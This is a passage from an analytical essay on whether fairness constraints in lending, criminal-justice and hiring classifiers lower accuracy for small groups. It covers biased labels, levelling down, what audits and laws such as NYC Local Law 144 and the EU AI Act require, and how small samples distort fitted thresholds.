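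Compared with applying MirrorFair to both groups, this made no significant difference to overall accuracy in 28 of the 32 tasks, raised it in 2 and lowered it in 2. The privileged group kept more of its favourable predictions, but the gap between the groups' selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. The overall selection rate rose an average of 3.3 points above the baseline, compared with 2.3 points when MirrorFair was applied to both groups. A lender with a fixed number of loans might not be able to approve the additional applicants.

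Chen and colleagues call the new version a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This is true of the groups' selection rates and true positive rates, but not necessarily of their accuracy. The privileged group's predictions don't change, so its accuracy doesn't either, and any overall loss of accuracy relative to the baseline comes entirely from the unprivileged group.

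Chen and colleagues also tested a stronger version that resembles the lender's adjustment in the opening example. It left the privileged group's predictions alone and moved the unprivileged group's threshold until the selection rates matched. Overall accuracy was significantly lower than with ordinary MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks and higher in none, so they rejected this version. All of the accuracy lost relative to the baseline must have come from the unprivileged group's predictions, but we can't calculate how far that group's accuracy fell without the groups' sizes and accuracies.

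### Image models that became less accurate for everyone

A constraint can also make predictions worse for every group. Zietlow and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise 13 attributes in CelebA photographs and compared accuracy for people labelled male and those not labelled male. They tested existing fairness methods, including oversampling, penalties for unequal error rates and synthetic training images. These methods reduced the gaps that equal opportunity and equalized odds measure, but they lowered average accuracy in both groups, and more in the group with the higher accuracy. All but one also lowered the true positive rate.

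Zietlow and colleagues explain this by how large image models learn.

1. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which gives every group an error rate close to zero on those images.
2. Error rates that are all close to zero are also nearly equal, so a constraint applied to the training images has almost nothing to correct.
3. The remaining gap appears on new images, where the network generalises better for one group than for the other.
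4. A fairness method that doesn't measure errors on new images can still reduce this gap by making the network worse for everyone, because random or constant predictions have equal error rates in every group.

Tabular data are different because the features rarely determine the label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average error on the training data was 9%, so the fairness methods could still redistribute errors. Selection rates moved in the same directions on the training and test data, which suggests that the methods' effects carried over to new people.

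The explanation applies only to criteria that a perfect model satisfies. When base rates differ between groups, a perfect model does not satisfy demographic parity, which may be why predictions for people without blond hair changed so much in the CelebA models that Lei and colleagues trained.

A group's size can affect how well a network generalises, but Zietlow and colleagues note that some groups are harder to learn for other reasons. They didn't vary group size in these comparisons. Their results show that the parity gap can shrink without predictions becoming more accurate for either group, so a loss of accuracy for one group doesn't always come with a gain for the other.

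### Which experiments can show an effect of group size

The table sorts the experiments by what they measured and whether they varied the size of a group.

| Experiment | Constraint | Who lost, and by which measure | Was group size varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Khern-am-nuai, mortgages | Demographic parity | Black applicants lost 14.7 points of accuracy, others 1.8 | No. Black applicants were 7.7% |
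| Lei and colleagues, single models | Demographic parity | The smaller group's selection rate moved most. Group accuracy not reported | No. The smaller group was always 20% |
| Lei and colleagues, shared model on Adult | Demographic parity | The minority client lost 7.7 points of accuracy, the others 0.4 | Yes, but the amount of training data also changed |
| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, COMPAS | Demographic parity | Black people lost 23.5 points of agreement with COMPAS categories, others 3.7 | No. Black people were 44.5% |
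| Chen and colleagues, tabular data | Several | Privileged groups had lower selection and true positive rates. Group accuracy not reported | No. Group sizes not reported |
| Zietlow and colleagues, images | Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Both groups lost accuracy | No |

In both experiments that report group accuracy under demographic parity, the group whose selection rate changed most also lost the most accuracy. That group was small in the mortgage data, but it was almost half of the population in the COMPAS data, where the parity model's tendency to rate everyone low risk was enough to produce the loss. A large loss in one group therefore does not by itself show that the group's size caused it.

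Only the shared-model experiment compares the accuracy loss for similar people when their group is large and when it is small, and it reports accuracy by client rather than by group. A cleaner test would vary only the smaller group's share, with the same dataset, constraint and number of training records, and report each group's accuracy at every share. Goethals and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset varied the group's share but measured only the overall effect.

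## When a drop in measured accuracy is a harm

Suppose an experiment did isolate the effect of group size and showed that a parity constraint had lowered a small group's measured accuracy by 10 points. It would not yet show that the constraint had wronged anyone. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The recorded labels are right, so every disagreement with them is a mistake.
2. The mistakes are bad for the people whom the model misclassifies.
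3. The developer could have avoided the loss.
4. The constraint brings the group no gain that outweighs the loss.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, and critics have challenged all of them.

### When the labels are wrong

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the first premise for criminal justice. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime if released. Developers can't observe that, so they use rearrest. The guide to COMPAS counts any new misdemeanor or felony within two years. But police don't arrest all offenders at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, yet police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. An accurate model of rearrest will reproduce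 that difference. A constraint that narrows it can therefore lower measured accuracy without making the model worse at predicting crime.

This shows that the measured drop in accuracy under a constraint can be larger than the real one, but not how much larger. An arrest record can be wrong because police arrested someone who had done nothing, or because they missed someone who had offended. The marijuana figures suggest that police miss more of the offences that white people commit. Adding those offences to the records would narrow the gap in base rates, so a well-chosen model would lose less accuracy under parity. But it would not make a Black defendant's recorded offence false. In the follow-up data, the parity model rated 143 more Black people with a recorded reoffence as low-risk than the baseline did. To count those ratings as correct, we would need evidence that the arrests were unfounded,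 or that the offences were too minor to matter to a parole board.

The argument is stronger when the label is a judgement about a person. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that COMPAS gave Black people risk scores 12% to 19% higher than those it gave otherwise similar people. A model that agrees less with those scores may only have stopped reproducing the excess.

### How a constraint can undo biased labels

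Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate than its unconstrained baseline if the labels are biased. A variation on the lender's data shows how.

Suppose half of each group would repay. The best possible model approves half of each group, and 80% of both its approvals and its refusals are correct. In the group of 100, it approves 50 people, of whom 40 would repay, and refuses 50, of whom 10 would repay. Suppose also that the lender's records wrongly list half of the smaller group's good borrowers as defaulters but are correct for the larger group.

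The best model would approve 50 people in the smaller group, but the records now list 20 of them as good borrowers and 30 as defaulters. A model trained without a fairness constraint therefore refuses all 50, along with the rest of the group. The table compares this baseline with the best model. Both make the same decisions about the larger group.

| | Unconstrained baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|
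| Accuracy in the group of 100, recorded labels | 75% | 65% |
| Accuracy in the group of 100, true labels | 50% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy, recorded labels | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Overall accuracy, true labels | 77% | 80% |

According to the records, switching to the best model lowers accuracy by 10 points for the smaller group and by 1 point overall. But the smaller group's actual accuracy rises by 30 points.

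Equal opportunity leads the lender to the best model, even though the lender has to measure true positive rates on the faulty records.

1. The best model approves 20 of the 25 people in the smaller group whom the records list as good borrowers. That is a true positive rate of 80%, the same as in the larger group, so the model meets the constraint. The rate is unaffected because the records mislabel good borrowers equally often whether the model approves or refuses them.
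2. Refusing the whole smaller group gives a true positive rate of zero. To match that, the lender would have to refuse the whole larger group too, and accuracy there would fall from 80% to 50%.
3. Blum and Stangl proved that every other model that meets the constraint also makes more recorded mistakes than the best one.

The larger group counts for more in overall accuracy, which usually leads to more errors for the smaller group. Here it protects the smaller group, because the lender can't accept lower accuracy for the 100 people in that group without also accepting it for the 900 in the larger one.

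The general condition has two parts. Let p be the smaller group's population share and e the best model's error rate. Let ν be the fraction of the group's positive labels that the records turn negative, and let β₊ and β₋ be the fractions of its positive and negative cases that reach the training data at all. The best model makes fewer recorded mistakes than refusing everybody if

(1 − p)(1 − 2e) + p[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − eβ₋] > 0.

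A similar inequality ensures it also beats approving everybody. In the example, the left side is 0.54 − 0.02 = 0.52. If the group's share is at most a quarter and the best model's error rate is below a third, both inequalities hold for any bias that leaves some of the group's positive labels intact.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The best model must select the same fraction of each group and make errors equally often in both, which makes the true base rates equal. If the true base rates were 50% and 20%, as in the opening example, the theorem would not apply. The bias must also affect positive cases regardless of their features. If the records were wrong mainly about borrowers from one neighbourhood, the best model might no longer meet the constraint. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

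The choice of constraint also matters. Equalized odds would rule out the best model in the example, because its false positive rate on the recorded labels is 40% in the smaller group and 20% in the larger. Demographic parity would allow it, because selection rates don't depend on labels. But as Blum and Stangl point out, demographic parity fails when good borrowers are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. If half of the smaller group's good borrowers were missing and outcomes were perfectly predictable, the best model would select a third of that group's remaining records and half of the larger group's.

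In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande extended the result by proving that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also proved that the result holds when the best model's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed bound under one half. For arbitrary data, their guarantee covers a model that may abstain on uncertain cases, and it applies only to the cases the model decides. For an arbitrary class of models, the guarantee requires that the best model already satisfy equal opportunity and remain the best after small changes to the data. If each round of decisions biases the records again, recovery can become impossible. They also call these models of bias too simplistic to represent real historical bias.

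### Evidence that the labels are biased

In the lender's records, the constraint that helps the smaller group lowers that group's measured accuracy by 10 points, and a harmful constraint could produce the same drop. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the records.

The best evidence of whether labels are biased is a second, independent measurement of the outcome. Drug-use surveys provide one for drug arrests, but they can't show whether arrest records for violent crime are biased. A lender could check its records against borrowers' bank statements. It could also approve a random sample of applicants below its cut-off and see how many repay, whereas a court could hardly release a random sample of prisoners to see how many reoffend.

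Comparisons of how decision-makers treat different groups can also help. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of New York's stop-and-frisk policy that found a hit rate of 2.5% for Black people and 11% for white people, which suggests that police stopped Black people on weaker evidence. Blum and Stangl mention randomized studies in which evaluators gave lower scores to résumés from a disadvantaged group.

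A difference in base rates may mean that the labels are biased, but it does not prove it, even alongside a history of discrimination. Discrimination may also have left one group with lower incomes, so that fewer of its members can repay. In that case the labels are right about who would default, however unjust the cause, and approving people who then default could leave them worse off.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

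Even a real mistake can benefit the person it concerns. If a model wrongly rates a defendant low risk, the defendant may go home sooner, and any harm falls on other people. In lending, a wrong refusal hurts an applicant who would have repaid. A wrong approval is harder to judge, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than an applicant the lender refused.

Liu and colleagues studied such effects in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) and found that a fairness constraint can harm the disadvantaged group over time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, restate their model. A borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. If an applicant's probability of repaying is η, approval changes the score on average by

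75η − 150(1 − η).

With these numbers, an approval lowers the applicant's expected score whenever η is below 2/3. It lowers expected accuracy only if η is below 1/2, so every approval that lowers expected accuracy also lowers the applicant's expected score.

The same approvals can help when the stakes are different. Suppose ten members of the group of 100 each have a 40% chance of repaying, and four of them would in fact repay.

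| | Refuse all ten | Approve all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 4 | 6 |
| Total change in scores if repayment adds 75 and default subtracts 150 | 0 | −600 |
| Total change in scores if repayment adds 150 and default subtracts 75 | 0 | +150 |

Approving the ten lowers the group's accuracy by 2 points under either set of stakes, but it leaves the group worse off in total only under the first. In the opening example, 22 of the smaller group's 24 extra approvals go to people who default, so the group's scores fall under both sets of stakes.

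In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) tested several constraints on 100,000 simulated applicants, using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had studied. The applicants were 12% Black and 88% white, and about a third of the Black applicants would repay. The constraints lowered overall accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points. When repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150, the unconstrained models raised Black applicants' average score. Most of the constrained models lowered it, and demographic parity lowered it the most. Only a constraint that equalised error rates did about as well as no constraint. White applicants' average gain barely changed.

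The harm depended on how much repayment and default changed an applicant's score. When repayment added 100 points and default subtracted 100, only demographic parity still lowered Black applicants' average score, although three other constraints remained worse than no constraint. When repayment added 150 points and default subtracted 75, most of the differences between models shrank, but demographic parity was still the worst.

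Jorgensen and colleagues also varied Black applicants' share of the data, which few experiments do, raising it from 12% to 50% and then to 88% without changing the group's repayment rate. As the share rose, the harm from the constraints shrank, and at 88% the constrained models affected Black applicants' scores about as much as the unconstrained one did. They conclude that the composition of the data mattered little, but we would expect this pattern if demographic parity moves the smaller group's threshold furthest. The pattern is in people's outcomes rather than in accuracy.

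The simulation used only two features, credit score and race, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life goes. It also assumed that refusing someone does them no harm. In medicine, as Valdrighi and colleagues note, an ineffective treatment may leave a patient no worse off, while refusing treatment lets the disease progress.

We can't tell who benefited by looking at later accuracy either. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated borrowers whose scores fell if they defaulted and otherwise stayed the same. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default. Their scores dropped, so the lender correctly refused them in the next round and its accuracy improved.

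### Losses that help nobody

The third premise, that the developer could have avoided the loss, is easiest to defend when the loss helps no one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell imagine a lung cancer prediction system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can narrow the gap in two ways.

1. They can change the least certain low-risk predictions for Black patients to high risk. The system then catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and its accuracy falls.
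2. When more false alarms would be unacceptable, they can close the rest of the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

Both changes lower measured accuracy. The first may still be good for Black patients, because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, but the second is levelling down.

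Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons to reject levelling down. It needlessly harms the better-served group where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, which can stigmatise them and weaken social solidarity. It misses a chance to reduce long-standing inequalities, which is the purpose of equality law. And it conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require everyone to have enough.

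These reasons cover the earlier example of a small advantaged group whose good borrowers lose loans that nobody else gains, but they don't cover every loss in an advantaged group. A lender with a fixed number of loans must refuse some people in one group to approve more in the other, so those refusals help someone.

A drop in accuracy that helps someone may still be avoidable if another model would help as much with a smaller drop. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely here on work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, and that developers should look for the less discriminatory ones. Developers have to compare the models' accuracy within each group as well, because models with equal overall accuracy can differ widely in accuracy for a small group, as Models A and B did earlier.

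Such a search won't always succeed. In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's series of COMPAS models, accuracy fell as the parity gap narrowed. When base rates differ, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable, so protecting the smaller group from them means loosening the constraint or moving errors to the larger group. Whether the smaller group's loss was avoidable then depends on how much accuracy the developer may reasonably ask the larger group to give up.

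### Gains that could outweigh the loss

An egalitarian can answer the case against levelling down by holding that equality matters in itself. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), argues that an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anybody. On this view, equal cancer detection is better in one respect even if the system achieves it by missing more cancers. But most egalitarians also value health, so they can agree that the change is worse overall.

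The reply also works only if the constraint equalises something that matters. If equal approval rates leave one group with many more defaults, the groups' financial positions may become less equal. An egalitarian who cares about how people's lives go would then have a reason to oppose the constraint.

A fairness constraint can also bring material gains to both the lender and the applicants if it leads the lender to approve people just below its usual cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender that loses five times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, so it approves only people with at least an 83% chance of repaying. Approving some Black applicants just below that cut-off reduced the lender's later losses, because those who repaid became better credit risks.

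A group can gain in total while some of its members lose, much as overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while one group's accuracy falls. Some of the borrowers who gain a loan repay it, while others default and see their credit scores fall. Anyone who defends the constraint because it benefits the group has to explain why the defaulters should bear that harm.

### A test for a reported loss

Four questions help to decide whether a reported loss of accuracy is a harm.

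1. **Which errors rose?** Wrong refusals of a loan or a treatment usually hurt the people refused. Wrong approvals need an estimate of what happens to people afterwards.
2. **For whom?** The answer should give the number of people in each group who gained and lost, and say whether anyone gained because others lost.
3. **Measured against which labels?** A recorded event such as a missed payment is better evidence than a past decision, and either may need an independent check.
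4. **Compared with which available model?** A loss is hard to justify if another model would have brought the same benefits with fewer harmful errors.

The mortgage study shows why the size of an accuracy drop isn't enough to tell whether it is a harm. Accuracy was measured against the lenders' own decisions, which the study found to be racially biased, and the new errors for Black applicants were mostly approvals. The drop is therefore strong evidence that the constrained model departed from the lenders' practice, but weak evidence that it would have harmed Black applicants. Repayment records for similar applicants whom other lenders approved would be a better guide to whether it would have.

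## What an audit must report to reveal the loss

People have to notice a loss of accuracy before they can ask whether it is a harm, but most of the figures auditors publish can stay the same or improve while a model becomes less accurate for a small group.

### One loss and seven figures

Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority group. Without a fairness constraint, its model correctly classifies 95% of minority applicants and 85% of majority applicants. To satisfy demographic parity, the lender approves 120 more minority applicants, of whom 10 would repay and 110 would default. Accuracy for the minority falls to 85%, and decisions about the majority don't change.

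| Figure | Baseline | Constrained model | When it can stay flat or improve while the minority loses accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 85% | The majority gains enough to cancel the loss |
| Parity gap (selection rates) | 12 points | 0 points | Selection rates move closer, whoever the model selects |
| Selection-rate ratio (lower rate divided by higher) | 0.76 | 1.00 | Selection rates move closer, whoever the model selects |
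| Balanced accuracy | 86.0% | 85.0% | The model improves enough on the rarer label |
| Gap in group accuracy | 10 points | 0 points | The minority starts with higher accuracy, or the majority loses at least as much |
| Worst-group accuracy | 85% | 85% | The minority starts above the least accurate group and doesn't fall below that group's old level |
| Change in minority accuracy | n/a | −10 points | Never |

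The constrained model's results alone show equal selection rates and equal accuracy in both groups. Compared with the unconstrained model, overall accuracy is one point lower, but that drop could have come from the majority. A careful reader could infer from two other rows that the initially more accurate group lost 10 points, because worst-group accuracy stayed at 85% while the gap closed from 10 points to zero. But only the change in each group's accuracy directly shows which group that was.

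Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting worst-group accuracy, because a constraint can't improve it by making predictions worse for everyone. This measure would reveal a loss in a minority that already had the lowest accuracy, but it misses the loss in this example because the minority started with the highest. They advise against using the worst group's true positive rate, since a model with many false positives can easily score well on it. In the example, the minority's true positive rate rises from 93.4% to 96.1% as its accuracy falls by 10 points.

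Measuring the accuracy gap separately for each true label doesn't solve the problem either. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, take the largest accuracy gap between any two groups for each true label, then average those gaps. The lender's baseline correctly classifies 93.4% of the minority's good borrowers and 96.0% of its defaulters, compared with 85% of each in the majority. The constrained model correctly classifies 96.1% and 78.2% in the minority. The average gap shrinks from 9.7 points to 8.9 because a gap counts the same whether the minority's accuracy is above or below the majority's.

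### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The change in a group's accuracy still needs to be split by type of error. If we measure both kinds of error as a percentage of the whole group, then

group accuracy loss = rise in wrong approvals + rise in wrong refusals.

In the example, wrong approvals rise from 25 to 135 and wrong refusals fall from 25 to 15, so the group's accuracy falls by 11 − 1 = 10 points.

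An auditor can provide this detail without publishing anyone's records. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) express six common fairness measures using only eight counts: the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each of two groups. If an auditor published those counts for both the baseline and the constrained model, readers could calculate every figure in the table above.

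The counts matter most when nearly all of a group's members have the same true label. Suppose only 50 people in a group of 1,000 would repay, and the lender has three models to choose from.

| | Cautious model | Model that refuses everybody | Generous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 0 | 100 |
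| Would default, refused | 930 | 950 | 850 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.9% | 50.0% | 84.7% |

Replacing the cautious model with one that refuses everybody lowers the group's accuracy by one point, but all 30 good borrowers who had loans lose them. Replacing the cautious model with the generous one lowers accuracy by 7 points, but 10 more good borrowers get loans and balanced accuracy rises by almost 6 points. Balanced accuracy gives the 50 good borrowers as much weight as the 950 defaulters, so it can rise even when total mistakes increase. The higher balanced accuracy doesn't establish that the generous model is better for the group, because that model also approves 80 more loans that end in default.

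Other measures have a different weakness when labels are lopsided. Brzezinski and colleagues generated every possible combination of the eight counts for a dataset of 56 people, about 553 million, to study how the measures changed with the proportions of labels and groups. Gaps in true positive rates and in precision were more sensitive to lopsided labels than gaps in accuracy. Some measures were also undefined for some combinations. For example, a group in which nobody would repay has no true positive rate, which an auditor should report as missing rather than as zero.

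### The missing baseline

An auditor can't calculate a change in accuracy without a baseline from the unconstrained model, and an outside auditor usually sees only the final model. The developer may have deleted the unconstrained model or never trained one.

Greater access to the final model would help only in part. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines 116 audits published under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. It recommends that future laws give auditors more than a view of a system's inputs and outputs, for example by letting them run any tests they like through a protected connection. With the right labels, such tests could measure the final model's errors in each group, but not how many errors a different model would have made.

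The exception is when the developer imposed the constraint only by adjusting thresholds after training. An auditor with the scores and labels can then recover the baseline by resetting the thresholds, as in Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing.

An earlier audit of the same product is a poor substitute for the baseline. Gerchick and colleagues collected 25 reports for 2023 but found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Even a complete series of audits would usually cover different applicants each year, so a group's accuracy could change even if the tool stayed the same.

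The developer can avoid the problem by keeping a record for each person in a test set that neither model used in training. The record needs only four entries:

1. the person's group
2. the true label
3. the unconstrained model's prediction
4. the constrained model's prediction.

Linking each person's predictions from the two models also reveals changes that cancel out in the group's accuracy. If minority accuracy is 85% under both models, the constraint may have changed nothing, or 100 people may have gone from a right prediction to a wrong one while another 100 went the other way. If the developer also keeps the unconstrained model, later auditors can score new applicants with both models. If the developer kept neither the predictions nor the unconstrained model, the auditor could retrain a baseline on the original data without the constraint. If that isn't possible, the audit should list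 the group's loss as unknown.

The two models must also have the same objective, or the comparison will mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of a different goal. In the earlier case, parity moves the minority's threshold from 0.50 to 0.23. If the minority's repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's accuracy falls from 75.0% to 67.7%, a loss of 7.3 points. But if the developer supplies a baseline built for profit, which approves only applicants with at least an 82% chance of repaying, the constraint will seem to have raised the minority's accuracy by about 3 points. This is because the baseline refuses many people who would probably repay, so its accuracy in the minority is only 64.8%. A lender whose objective is profit should train both models for profit, then report each group's errors and their costs alongside accuracy.

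### What US employment rules ask for

The best-known US test, the four-fifths guideline, uses only selection rates and requires no information about accuracy. Federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The lender's baseline would fail this test with a ratio of 0.76, and its constrained model would pass with 1.00. The guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also cover how employers should validate a hiring test. Gerchick and colleagues note that the four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

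The federal government moved away from the guidelines in 2026. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in a June opinion that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact and validation is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules on July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) put rescinding the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, which did not itself change the law, as the law firm Ogletree points out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to the White House for review.

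City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its final rule bar employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The rule sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require any measure of accuracy.

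Requiring accuracy in hiring is difficult in practice because an employer can observe how well the people it hires perform, but not how well those it rejected would have performed. An auditor could still report how often the tool's recommendations agreed with a separate assessment of the same applicants, if that assessment was reliable.

Selection rates can be uninformative under the New York rule. Gerchick and colleagues note that employers set their own cut-offs, so the share scoring above the median may differ from the share who advance. Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too few real records, and in one case these were randomly generated scores. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the required audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender.

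### Categories under 2%

The final New York rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city added this exclusion after public comments on an earlier draft. The auditor must explain the omission and still publish the number of applicants in that category and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

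In the city's example, 17 of the roughly 2,570 applicants whose sex and race are known (0.7%) are Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects 7 of them, for an impact ratio of 0.789. This is the only ratio in the example below four-fifths, and the rule would allow an auditor to omit it. Selecting just one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90. Publishing the count with an explicit warning about uncertainty would be more useful than omitting the ratio.

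Gerchick and colleagues found that, in real audits, the exclusion often removed the impact ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. Missing demographic data made the problem worse. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and some audits had more applicants with missing information than without. When a category has only a few known members, even a small amount of missing data means its true impact ratio could be almost anything.

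Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC. Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* describes a 2–1 vote on July 21, 2026 to propose ending that report and several others. The EEOC accepted comments until August 24 (EEOC, 2026). If the proposal becomes final, the city's definition will refer to a report employers no longer have to file, and the city may need to write its own list.

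A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the existing requirements "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found few problems, whereas the comptroller found 17 potential violations. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Better enforcement would produce more complete selection rates, but it wouldn't reveal a loss of accuracy.

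### Group accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to document accuracy by group. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, along with its expected overall accuracy. Article 13 requires the instructions for organisations using the system to include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act sets no selection-rate test like the four-fifths guideline.

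In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The Act also requires providers to document what a system is designed to optimise and some of the trade-offs they made, which could help a regulator reconstruct a baseline. But it doesn't require them to report an unconstrained model's accuracy, so the lender could report 85% accuracy for each group without disclosing that its unconstrained model had classified 95% of the minority correctly.

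## How few records distort both the constraint and the check

If the minority group has few records, an audit that compares each group's accuracy with and without the constraint can miss a real loss or report one that didn't happen. The shortage also causes problems earlier, when the developer sets the thresholds meant to produce parity.

### A small share and a small sample

A minority group's share of the population determines its weight in overall accuracy, while the number of its members in the data determines how precisely a developer can estimate its rates. A group with a small share usually has few records too. Collecting more data fixes the shortage of records but doesn't change the group's weight in overall accuracy.

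The table shows these effects separately, using the earlier example of a 30-point gap in selection rates and a score density of 1. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. For a selection rate r measured on n people, it is √(r(1 − r)/n).

| Minority's population share | All records | Minority records | Minority's accuracy loss under exact parity | Standard error of a 50% selection rate in the minority |
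|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 7.3 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 250 | 100 | 3.2 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 25,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |

*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* makes the same distinction for overall accuracy. Parity causes some loss in the whole population, and a finite dataset can add more because the developer has to estimate each group's threshold. The thresholds are hardest to estimate when few people score near them, because moving a threshold then barely changes the selection rate, and many different thresholds fit the data about equally well.

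Selection rates don't depend on true labels, so a lender can also estimate them from applicants whose outcomes it never learned. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), which studies models that can abstain from a prediction, shows that enough unlabelled data can bring a model as close to demographic parity as the developer wants. The extra data would fix the estimation error, but the 7.3-point loss in the table would remain.

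Collecting extra records only from the minority makes its rates easier to estimate. But with the threshold method of Zeng and colleagues, it also gives the minority more weight, unless the developer supplies each group's true share of the population.

### Why a fitted threshold misses its target

Suppose the lender wants to approve half of each group. It sets one threshold at the middle score of its 100 minority applicants and another at the middle score of the other 900. The parity gap in those records is zero, but the middle score of 100 people is rarely the middle score of the population they came from. Among new applicants, the selection rate will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points in the minority and 1.7 points in the majority. The gap between the groups will exceed 5 points about one time in three.

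Equal opportunity is harder to meet because only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate. If 20 of the 100 minority applicants would repay, the standard error of a 90% true positive rate is 6.7 percentage points.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, showed the problem with 1,000 simulated records. When they used Zeng and colleagues' method to enforce equal opportunity, the gap on test data substantially exceeded the tolerance. Their own method chooses thresholds that keep the gap within a tolerance α with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that such thresholds exist if the number of people with positive labels in each group is at least

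log(δ/2) / log(1 − α).

For a 5-point tolerance and 95% confidence, the minimum is 72 minority applicants who would repay, or 360 minority applicants in total if a fifth of them would. This minimum is of limited use because the proof relies on setting each group's threshold at the highest score among those who would repay, which equalises the true positive rates by approving almost nobody. For a true positive rate near 90%, a rough calculation gives about 140 minority applicants who would repay, or 700 in total, even if the lender knows the larger group's rate exactly.

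Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, extend this kind of guarantee to attribute-blind models. Mistakes in inferring each person's group increase such a model's error. If the constraint is too strict, the extra error may stay too large for the model's predictions to be useful.

A lender that wants to be confident that the gap among new applicants will stay within its limit has to aim for a smaller gap in its own data. With 100 minority records and 900 others, aiming for exact parity keeps the gap among new applicants within 10 points about 94% of the time, so a lender that would accept a 10-point gap has to aim for none. In the earlier example, this raises the minority's accuracy loss from 3.2 points to 7.3. A small sample can therefore worsen the loss that comes from being a small share of the population.

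### Simulations with a very small group

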